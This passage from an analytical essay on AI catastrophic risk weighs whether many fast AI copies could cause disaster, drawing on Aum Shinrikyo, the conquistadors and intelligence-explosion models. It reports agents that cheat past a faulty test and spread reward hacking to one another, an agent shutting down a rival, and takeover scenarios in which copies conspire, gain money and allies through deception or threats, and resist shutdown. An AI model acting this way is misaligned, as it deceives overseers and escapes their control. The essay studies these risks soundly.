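They also produced only a design. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) that designing a bomb is trivial compared with making the fissile material and assembling the device. The experiment's own report estimated that plants to produce the material would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. That is far less than the Manhattan Project's $2 billion, but twenty-five days of fast thinking would not have built the plants.

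Frank also disagreed with the popular belief that the secret of the bomb could fit on a few sheets of paper. He thought understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied weapons design, call the missing part tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain through practice and from colleagues who already have it. Much of it is never written down, so an AI that had read every published paper might still lack it.

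### Aum Shinrikyo

Decades later, Selden said a terrorist group could develop a nuclear weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of resources and some trained scientists. It tried to obtain nuclear weapons but put far more effort into biological and chemical ones.

By 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had predicted an apocalypse and later decided the cult should help bring it about. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, describes the programme as the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside a government.

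The cult made several biological attacks between 1990 and 1993 and apparently harmed no one. In March 1995 its members released the chemical nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Jean Pascal Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. A global catastrophe as defined here would kill nearly eight million times as many people.

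Much of what outsiders know about the failures comes from a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and published by the think tank CNAS. His team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult (CNAS, 2011). Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, draws on it to identify several causes of the failures.

The scientists lacked tacit knowledge. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that the head of the biological programme had never learned to work with bacteria, which Danzig said takes a "hands-on feel". Danzig thought written instructions were more useful to a trained person in chemistry than in biology, which may partly explain why the chemical programme did better.

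The programme was also poorly organised. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out many of the crimes themselves, and the programme's direction often depended on his whims. Members investigated earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. They moved quickly from one project to another and paid little attention to technical difficulties.

Secrecy further hampered the cult's weapons work. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers, apparently because it feared that investigators could trace its purchases. In 1990, after police arrested three of its leaders for fraud, the cult dismantled its weapons sites because it wrongly expected a raid on them.

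Asahara had his own explanation. He decided that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

### Which obstacles more copies or speed would remove

Copies of an AI would help most by reducing carelessness. They could spend thousands of hours checking a project, and would be less likely than Asahara's followers to abandon it to pursue an earthquake machine. Haste would matter less if the copies thought quickly. But if someone like Asahara were still giving the orders, the copies might carry out his bad ideas more efficiently. That problem would disappear only if the AIs were in charge or if he listened to them.

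Secrecy would be easier in one respect, because copies of the AI could replace specialists who might talk. But investigators could still trace the group's purchases, and the owner of the computers might notice what the copies were doing.

Tacit knowledge is the hardest obstacle to judge. An AI could watch someone work and explain each mistake, which might replace some of the experience a beginner lacks. But the person would still need practice, and the AI could give good advice only if it had learned things that few people write down. More copies wouldn't help if they all lacked the same knowledge, and faster ones would still have to wait for physical trial and error.

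Bleek also thinks the biological programme had so many problems that solving one would probably have left others to stop it. If a group had to overcome five obstacles, with a one in five chance at each, it would succeed once in 3,125 attempts. If AI removed two of the obstacles, the group would succeed once in 125. The project would still almost certainly fail, but its chance of success would be 25 times higher. These numbers are invented, and real obstacles are not independent, but the example shows how AI could greatly increase a danger without making success likely.

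### Failures and attempts that never happened

People remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won, so their cases may not be typical. Kokotajlo denies that he picked convenient examples. He argues that three such conquests came from one small region within a few decades, and that the Americas had no other empires of that size to attack. When someone at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around without finding much and starved.

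Some failures were more serious. A Macmillan textbook of American history lists Juan Ponce de León, whom Calusa warriors killed in Florida in 1521, and Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, whose settlement on the Georgia coast failed because of sickness and attacks. Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition ended in a shipwreck. Hernando de Soto set out in 1539 to find another Peru with more than 600 men, over three times as many as Pizarro had at Cajamarca, but never found one. Later attempts to settle Florida failed so often that Philip II of Spain halted them in the 1560s, according to the encyclopedia article *The Western Invasion*. Dyck adds Pedro de Alvarado's failed attempt to seize the northern part of the Inca empire.

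Kokotajlo is right that most of these men were not attacking a great empire, but that suggests the target mattered at least as much as the attackers. De Soto was an experienced conquistador with weapons similar to Pizarro's, and there is no obvious reason to think he was less intelligent.

The winners also wrote much of the history. HistoryNet reports that Restall considers Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was extremely lucky and later exaggerated his own part in events. Kokotajlo says that if the conquistadors had no special cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, because an AI would need less cunning to do the same. That is true only if something other than luck explains their success, since an AI could not count on being as lucky as Cortés.

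Failed attempts at mass harm are even easier to miss. The authorities did not notice Aum's first biological attacks in 1990, and investigators learned about the programme mainly because the sarin attack led to arrests. A similar group that gave up earlier might have left no public record. The historical record also cannot include an attempt that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to study it.

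But the biggest gap in the record is that hardly anyone has tried. Bleek knows of only two efforts outside governments to make and spread biological weapons of this kind, Aum's and the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001, and the letters were not an attempt to end civilisation. Two cases without mass deaths are very weak evidence about the odds. Even if each attempt had a 50% chance of causing mass deaths, both would fail a quarter of the time. Aum performed so badly that its chance was surely far lower, but a more competent group might have had a much better one. Danzig's team compared the situation to Russian roulette, with many harmless chambers and some loaded ones.

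### Intelligence as one input among several

Differences in intelligence explain little about who succeeded in these cases. Pizarro and de Soto differed mainly in what they found when they arrived. The young physicists were probably better scientists than Aum's, but they too would have needed industrial plants and several hundred workers to produce a weapon. Aum had buildings, money and willing members, but it failed partly because it lacked practical skill and good management.

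These cases also suggest that competent thinking can be enough, especially if others have already solved the main problems. Copies of an AI might supply that thinking, but the other requirements would be harder to meet. The copies might earn or steal money and persuade people to help them, but they could not create a divided empire to invade. However, they might be able to wait for a crisis, watching many more places at once than Pizarro could.

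## From ability to catastrophe

Premise 5 is that whoever or whatever directs many fast AIs could turn their ability into a global catastrophe. This would take more than ability. The staff of a large university, for example, could probably design some terrible weapons, yet few people see universities as a threat to civilisation. The staff have no common plan to do harm, other people control the materials and most of the money, and someone would probably stop them. AIs acting on their own would likewise have to work together, obtain money and some means of acting in the physical world, and overcome whatever people and other AIs did to stop them. A person using AIs to do harm would find some of this easier.

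### Whether the copies would act together

Bostrom expects copies of one AI to share a goal, which makes his copy clan so formidable. But copies that start out identical can still have different goals, as identical twins do when each wants to win the same race. Copies can all work toward an aim that concerns the world, such as making one particular company rich, but they may be rivals if each copy's aim concerns its own work, such as getting a high score.

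Anthropic has seen such rivalry in a test. According to ITmedia's Japanese news report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026), several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good ratings. One of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5, shut down a competing agent. Being the same kind of AI did not guarantee loyalty, though copies might rarely do this in ordinary use, since Anthropic designed the test to bring out dangerous behaviour.

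Even copies that share an aim would have to find out that they share it, and a copy that proposes a plot risks being reported by another. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of reporting the plot, a group of 10 keeps it secret about 90% of the time. A group of 100 keeps it secret about 37% of the time, and a group of 1,000 almost never does.

This assumes that the copies decide independently, but they may not. If an argument that persuades one copy would persuade nearly all of them, a plot among a million copies could be as secure as one among ten. The similarity that makes copies poor at catching one another's mistakes would also help them conspire. But it could protect people too, because if one copy would report the plot, most of the others probably would as well.

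Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes between context-dependent and pervasive misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended). Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be likely to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment appeared only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if it were pervasive and nobody knew about it. The company considers severe misalignment of this second kind very unlikely in its current models.

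### How cheating spread among 20,000 agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents had to write programs to pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to get past the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

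OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. If the record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated. When the record showed only honest work, 4% cheated.

The cheating could also start without an example. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 out of 68 cheated. In a comparison group of team members who had an empty record and weren't told this, 4 out of 68 cheated. A single instruction that reaches every copy could therefore make many of them misbehave at once, even if they never communicate.

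An accepted cheat made cheating more common in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid warns that this ranking of models may depend on the setting, because Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

The experiments closest to a large population of copies used 12 networks of 256 agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated, as well as some honest agents. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

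This is far from joint planning. An agent that cheated passed the test whether or not the others cheated. It didn't have to do its share of a larger plan, keep a secret, or give anything up now in the hope that other agents would do their part later. Similarly, people who notice colleagues padding their expenses may start to do it too, without planning anything together.

The agents also seem to have copied a method rather than joined a cause. When the cheating agent sent its teammates a message in favour of the cheat, 53 out of 84 cheated, compared with 54 out of 84 without the message. The habit was not very durable either. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. (Agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation did often cheat again on a new problem.)

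Honest agents could often stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and a second warning to 2. But in another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

The results expose a weakness in safety tests that examine copies of a model one at a time. A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna this way would have found that it rarely cheated, and might have expected the same of a team of copies. Copies of the same model can also diverge quickly. After three rounds, about 70% of the agents in the silent networks were still following the rule, and the rest were not.

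### Money, allies and a place to run

Copies that wanted to act together would start out on machines that people own. In the appendix to his essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that they would need one or more "AI headquarters", where they could run, do research and build equipment without anyone shutting them down. They might buy property with money earned from trading or inventions. They might also recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises to treat them well later. A headquarters that grew strong enough could deter attack, as many fairly small countries do today.

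Karnofsky calls these ideas speculative and does not rely on any one of them. He thinks it would be unwise to count on stopping a huge, coordinated population of AIs in any particular way, such as by switching off servers. This warning is reasonable, but it makes his argument hard to test, because an objection to one route does not rule out the others.

The copies might make money more slowly than he suggests. Those trading on financial markets would tend to notice the same opportunities and compete for the profits. Copies that invented a new medicine would still have to test it on patients, get it approved and find a manufacturer, while rival firms lobbied against it. A hundred million copies would have to wait as long for trial results as a single inventor does. They could borrow against the expected profits, though, if investors were confident enough.

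Karnofsky's scenario, which he sets in about 2036, also leaves out most of the politics. Governments that expected AI to decide the balance of power would presumably not leave it to companies. They might put AIs to work on weapons and surveillance, and build them heavily guarded sites with independent power supplies. The AIs would then not need to find a headquarters. But several rival governments would be watching for a sudden advance by anyone else, and one of them might attack the site first.

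Karnofsky argues that AIs could act without bodies by recruiting people or by operating robots and military equipment remotely. He expects companies and armies to give AIs control of many machines because doing so is useful. He thinks the situation might be even more dangerous if people were more cautious and ran few AIs, because a single AI could then make many copies of itself with little competition for server space.

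The first part of this reply is convincing, since people already act on what AIs tell them and let them operate software. The second part is more doubtful, because people who did not depend on AIs would lose much less by shutting down the servers, and the AI would have fewer machines to act through.

### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the danger comes from an AI's power, meaning its ability to change its environment, rather than from its intelligence. They also argue that people can limit an AI's power without limiting its intelligence. A simple program that controls the gates of a dam could flood a town, while a chess program that beats every human can only play chess.

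*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* breaks this power down further. An AI's effect depends on its abilities, how independently it operates, what resources it can use, which decisions people let it make, how it interacts with other systems, and the institutions around it. For example, someone can reject a payment that an AI recommends, but has no such chance if the AI can make the payment itself. Running a thousand more copies of an AI would not by itself give it permission to make payments.

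The distinction between ability and power weakens the comparison between AIs and a country. A country has land, an army and a government, while 50 million copies of an AI in a data centre have only what their owners allow them. But an AI can gain power through its abilities. One that does good work will probably get more responsibility, and one that can persuade people or earn money can obtain things that nobody meant to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to control what AIs can do in the world, but it doesn't guarantee that people will keep that control.

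José Luis Ricón argues in an essay on Nintil that an AI in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, however clever it was, and that even in 17th-century London it might be severely constrained. Today, though, an AI could rent computers fairly anonymously and deal with people who never expect to meet it. He complains that writers on AI risk often assume that the AI would win. He thinks the odds depend on how well society prepares, and that making society more resilient may be easier than making every AI safe.

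Ricón nevertheless thinks Karnofsky is essentially right, although he considers the scenario less likely. He doesn't think the number of AIs matters much, because one well-organised system with enough speed, memory and planning ability could cause a lot of harm.

Requiring fewer AIs does not necessarily mean the danger is greater, because Ricón has a different sort of AI in mind. His can perform any intellectual task that any living person can, at 100 times the speed, and it plans better than people do. Anyone who thinks better planning is the main danger has less reason to fear AIs without it, however many there are.

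His estimate of how many copies could run is also too low. He calculates that the 1,024 chips thought to have trained GPT-3, an early language model, had enough memory for only about 90 copies. But many copies can share one set of the model's parameters, so each copy doesn't need memory for its own set.

### Whether people and other AIs would stop them

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before any attempt by AIs to take over, but he is not confident that people could act on them in time. He compares such an attempt to a revolution, in which people may start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. In his scenario, AIs mostly behave well until they see such a chance, and the scattered incidents before then don't lead the world to stop using AI.

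Governments have also discovered many rebellions early and crushed them, so the comparison also suggests that people might stop an AI in time. There have already been warning signs from AI, and companies have responded to them. In September 2026, Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. Several researchers and industry leaders had also called for slower AI development.

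However, Cotra, whose earlier report supplied the figures for Karnofsky's population estimate, says the science of measuring this risk is very immature. Researchers have no settled way to find out whether a model might try to escape human control. A model that does well on a behavioural test may have learned only how to do well on the test. People could therefore see many worrying incidents and still disagree about whether to respond.

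People would also have AIs of their own. If a hundred million copies attack and a hundred million equally fast copies defend, the attackers have no advantage in speed or number. Karnofsky answers that this balance of power doesn't help if the AIs on both sides cooperate against humans.

That is true, but it assumes that AIs from several companies, trained in different ways and working for rival owners, would all prefer one another's success to that of the people they serve. This is a much stronger assumption than that copies of one model would cooperate, and even that is uncertain. Karnofsky's reply is more persuasive if nearly everyone uses the same model, because the attackers and defenders would then be copies of each other.

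Vaid's experiments provide some evidence that AIs can police one another. An AI reviewer that read the agents' code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that worked under this reviewer cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, even though the reviewer had nearly always rejected it. The cheating was also fairly easy to spot, so the reviewer might do worse against an AI that tried to hide what it was doing.

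Even if attackers and defenders had equal numbers of equally fast AIs, one side could have an advantage because the two sides have different work to do. If AIs on both sides find the same software flaw within an hour, attackers may be able to use it that day, while a hospital might need a month to test and install the fix. In an attack using a disease, the attackers would have to grow the organism, and the defenders would have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine. Faster thinking would not shorten either task much.

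Defenders also have some advantages. They can start before anyone attacks, and they can usually use more computing power because they don't have to hide. They may even benefit from using the same model as the attackers, since the attackers' copies are likely to overlook the same flaws as the defenders' copies. Defending AIs would therefore remove much of the advantage that number and speed give an attacker, but they would help least where protecting people takes a lot of slow physical work.

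### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Extinction would be much harder to cause than a catastrophe as defined here. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberate interference with the climate). The technology news site The Sociable quotes the study's conclusion that extinction would not be plausible in any of these scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". Even that actor would face significant constraints.

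The study's lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains its reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He regards pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than AI doom. People live all over the world in very different conditions, so it is difficult for any single disaster to reach them all. A disease that killed 99% of 8 billion people would still leave 80 million survivors.

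A determined attacker might combine several methods. According to the RAND study, a pathogen might then not need to kill more than 99% of people by itself. But each additional method brings its own practical obstacles, many of them physical. A large number of ordinary AIs could help with the planning, but they would still have to obtain the weapons and a way to use them.

The study is a good reason to doubt that ordinary AIs could easily cause extinction, but it is a much weaker objection to the claim that they could cause a global catastrophe. A disaster that killed 100 million people would leave nearly 99% of humanity alive. Intent to kill everyone also matters less, because a nuclear war could kill enormous numbers of people even if each side only wanted to defeat the other.

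### Routes that need no takeover

People who want to cause mass harm can meet several of the conditions for catastrophe on the AI's behalf. They can provide money, buildings and physical labor, and can give every copy the same instructions, so the copies don't need to agree secretly to work together. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as deliberate harm by people who use a capable model, and treats a sudden loss of control over AI as a separate risk.

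For someone planning such an attack, the copies would mainly be patient advisers. They could not provide materials, and might not be able to supply the tacit knowledge that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked. They might also refuse. Still, an attacker persuading AIs to help with a task is easier to imagine than AIs secretly forming their own plan across the world's data centres.

The person giving the instructions could also be a head of government or the head of an AI company. Ricón warns that AIs that reliably obey could create dangerous imbalances of power if society has no other protection. A leader who wants to seize complete control normally needs many officials and soldiers, some of whom may refuse or reveal the plan. If obedient AIs could do enough of that work, fewer people could stop the takeover. That could permanently disempower nearly everyone, even though a human remained in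 charge.

#### One expert skill

A model might also need to match the best human experts in only one ability. Software security is a good example because a model can find a flaw and test an attack on it entirely on a computer. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at hacking. In *Claude Mythos* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that unrestricted access would have given attackers ways into nearly all the software on Earth, including every major operating system. Anthropic first gave the model to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software.

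Mowshowitz says he takes Anthropic's word for much of this. Epoch AI's June 2026 assessment, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, was more cautious. From the public evidence, it found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

Many fast copies of an AI are very well suited to exploiting software flaws. Each copy can work on a different program, and a computer can quickly tell whether an attack has worked. A model could therefore be dangerous here even if it planned badly and had poor judgement about people. Project Glasswing also shows how defenders can benefit from using a model first, provided the developer is willing to delay its wider release and nobody steals it.

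Breaking into many computers would not by itself cause a global catastrophe. No cyberattack so far has killed anywhere near 100 million people. To kill that many, an attack would have to cut off essentials such as electricity and water over a very large area, for long enough that emergency supplies ran out. Counting software flaws is not enough to show that this could happen, because someone making the argument must also explain why repairs would fail for so long.

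#### The same mistake everywhere

Many copies could also do harm by accident. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to manage their medicines, and each AI has a 1% chance of making a dangerous mistake each day. If the mistakes are independent, about ten hospitals have a problem on a typical day, and the other 990 can help. If every hospital uses the same model and the copies always fail together, the average number of mistakes is the same, but they all happen at once. Nothing goes wrong on most days, but about once every hundred days all 1,000 hospitals have the problem and none of the others can help.

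Safety checks can fail in the same way. Suppose two countries each use an AI to judge whether the other has launched a nuclear attack, and each AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading a particular event. The chance that both misread it is 1 in a million if the systems err independently, but 1 in 1,000 if they are copies that respond identically. Two false alarms at once would be especially dangerous because each side's reaction would seem to confirm the other's fears.

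*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that adding safety checks gives little assurance if they all use the same model, data or mistaken assumption. Harm can also continue after people switch off the AI that caused it, if other people and systems have already acted on its output. High speed gives people less time to notice a mistake before the AI's copies act on it. None of this requires the AI to be particularly intelligent or have a harmful aim.

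#### Gradual dependence

A large population of merely competent AIs could also make people dependent on them. If AIs ran much of a country's banking, transport and medicine, switching them off might itself cause a disaster. The owners would still have the legal right and the physical means to do it, but the harm might be too great for them to go ahead. Switching the AIs off would be even harder if the people who used to do the work had retired and nobody had trained replacements. This route needs very large numbers of AIs that do ordinary jobs well, so it fits better than most takeover stories with the claim that AIs could cause a catastrophe without matching the smartest humans.

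However, dependence can be reversible. People depend on electricity without being controlled by it, and a society can keep manual systems and trained staff for emergencies. Evidence on whether dependence on AI would become permanent is hard to find now.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that, across all these routes, superintelligence is not necessary for AI to cause harm that spreads through society, because specialised skills, wide use and access to important systems can be enough. This conclusion is similarly limited, as it does not show that present or moderately capable AIs could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Showing that would require explaining how the harm would spread, why the safeguards would fail and why the survivors could never recover. An argument that AI could cause 100 million deaths would need only the first two explanations.

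### What METR concluded about current models

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. It had called the risk "very low" in February, according to ITmedia. In the evaluation group METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

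The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from public evidence. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto their review or remove parts of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

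The judgement is evidence that today's models could not yet cause a catastrophe on their own, even though they can run in very large numbers and much faster than people. Speed and numbers apparently did not make up for the abilities the models lacked. But the review covered only one company's models and only harm from misalignment, so it does not settle how much harm people could do with AI.

It also gives little reassurance about later models. If limited ability is the main protection, that protection weakens as ability grows, unless safeguards improve at least as quickly. A further review about two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger that AIs could speed up the development of better AIs. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have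 crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

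## Whether such AIs would stay less intelligent than the best humans

If limited ability is the main thing that keeps today's models from causing a catastrophe, the risk depends heavily on how long the limits last. Some writers accept that there could be a period with many moderately able AIs but expect it to be short, because such AIs would soon build more intelligent ones. Others think it could last for years. If the period is short, these AIs matter mainly as the builders of a superintelligence, and the familiar warnings about superintelligence apply. Any catastrophe during a longer period would have to come from the AIs' number and speed.

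AIs could do harm even during a short period of being less intelligent than the best humans. In three months, a copy running at 50 times human speed would do more than twelve years of thinking, which might be enough for a cyberattack. Some other routes to harm, such as making a whole society dependent on AI, would take much longer.

The period could also last longer than AI's mathematical results in 2026 might suggest. AI ability is so uneven that models could surpass every mathematician and still fall short of the best humans in other important ways for years.

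### How soon a million copies would follow

Yudkowsky and Soares think the number of copies will rarely be what holds an AI back. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that the hard part is getting computers to do something at all, and that doing it fast and in bulk comes soon after. For example, only the most powerful computers could at first recognise speech or draw three-dimensional scenes in real time, but within a few years less powerful ones could too. So if an AI could take over the world with a million copies, a million would probably be running before long. They estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running in August 2025.

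That figure also illustrates their point that one instance doesn't have to be like one person. If those instances generated the 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, each generated about 1,100 tokens a second. No single user received text that fast, so each instance was presumably serving many people at once.

This is a good argument that copies won't be scarce for long, but it doesn't show how long they will stay less intelligent than the best humans. A million copies could start work within days of a model's release and all lack the same ability. AIs would catch up with the best humans quickly only if the copies also produced more intelligent successors.

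### A loop of AIs improving AI

The best-known model of that process is in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They start with AIs that can do any job a remote research worker does at an AI company, hold the number of chips fixed, and ask whether progress in software alone would speed up or die away.

In the simplest version, one AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. The next doubling needs more papers, because researchers have already found the easiest improvements, but two AIs can now write papers. Whether each doubling comes faster than the last depends on whether the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers needed.

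| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes three times as many | Months | Papers needed if each takes one and a half times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the first case, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress tapers off. In the second, the doublings keep getting shorter, so that infinitely many would fit into eight months. Physical limits would end this acceleration, though nobody knows how soon.

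Eth and Davidson summarise the balance in a number called the returns to research, *r*. It is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, this equals 1 and progress is steady. Above 1 progress accelerates, and below 1 it slows. Papers that triple each time correspond to an *r* of about 0.63, and papers that grow by half to about 1.7.

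Progress could be fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. Suppose the software's performance takes a month to double the first time. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so it improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If *r* is 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

But in the simple version, the AIs never get smarter, and the chips just run more of them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a labour explosion and says that a model of a real intelligence explosion is still missing. Taken literally, the simple version therefore implies that the paper-writing AIs would lead to an enormous number of moderate AIs without ending the period of moderate AIs.

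Ord treats this as a lower limit, because the AIs could also work on making their successors smarter. Eth and Davidson think new abilities have mattered more than efficiency so far. Outside the simple version, they count an improvement in ability as a doubling if it adds as much intellectual output as doubling efficiency would. That conversion treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, which is the point in dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that on the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

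### Evidence on the returns to research

Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the research effort grew. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle.

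Chan and colleagues use newer estimates of *r*, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9, for three fields of AI research. If *r* stayed that high after AIs took over the research, and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But for two of the three fields, the range of plausible values includes numbers below 1. Computing power also grew rapidly while the software was improving, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. However, most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including these would raise *r*.

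These calculations start from AIs that can already do all of AI research, and such AIs may already be nearly as intelligent as the best humans. *Efficiency vs Capability*, by Karthik Tadepalli, instead estimates how the loop behaves while people still do some of the work. An explosion then requires fast enough growth in both the efficiency of AIs on tasks they can do and the share of tasks they can do. Each has its own version of *r*, and both must be above 1. The paper's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the share of tasks. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

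The second estimate suggests that the gaps in AI ability could close quickly. It uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a person would take. Each doubling of that length would automate about 60% of the work that still needs humans. The length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If both rates held, only about 8% of the work that needs humans today would still need them after a year.

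That assumes a model able to do long tasks can also do all the shorter ones, but real models still fail at some of them. The last few gaps may therefore be much harder to close than the trend implies.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that recursive self-improvement would sustain itself if each one-point rise in a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Companies could measure this gain. A rough calculation from engineers' reports puts it at about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold but has been rising. METR's (2026) note on the paper describes the calibration as very loose and says that two of the paper's authors cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

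Even if progress really accelerated, AIs might remain below the best humans in important ways. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AIs improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most other work needs. AIs could improve quickly at the narrow abilities but slowly at the broad ones, particularly where good training data is scarce or answers can't be checked quickly. Progress could also come in spurts. For instance, if software already gets 50% of the theoretical performance out of a chip, the best engineer in the world can at most double its performance.

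### When research needs experiments

A common objection to a software explosion is that AI research is experimental. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and that takes chips, which a software explosion doesn't supply. Unlike Trammell's ceiling on parallel research, this limit would apply even to one extremely fast researcher.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson alone, states the objection with a formula that economists use for factories:

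pace of progress = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*K* is the computing power for experiments and *L* is the amount of thinking, with both set to 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as thinking increases, and the pace of progress approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ). For a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling is 32, so unlimited thinking alone could not make progress more than 32 times as fast as it is now.

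| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times as much thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | None |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Critics at Epoch AI used −0.4, from American manufacturing, which would make AI progress at most six times as fast. Ideas would keep getting harder to find after that, so progress would slow again.

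Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 in AI research. Most of the economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, but a software explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments, and researchers need only one route to better AI that avoids the bottleneck. Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite limited chips at 10 to 40%, where an explosion means a gain in under a year equivalent to 100,000 times as much training compute.

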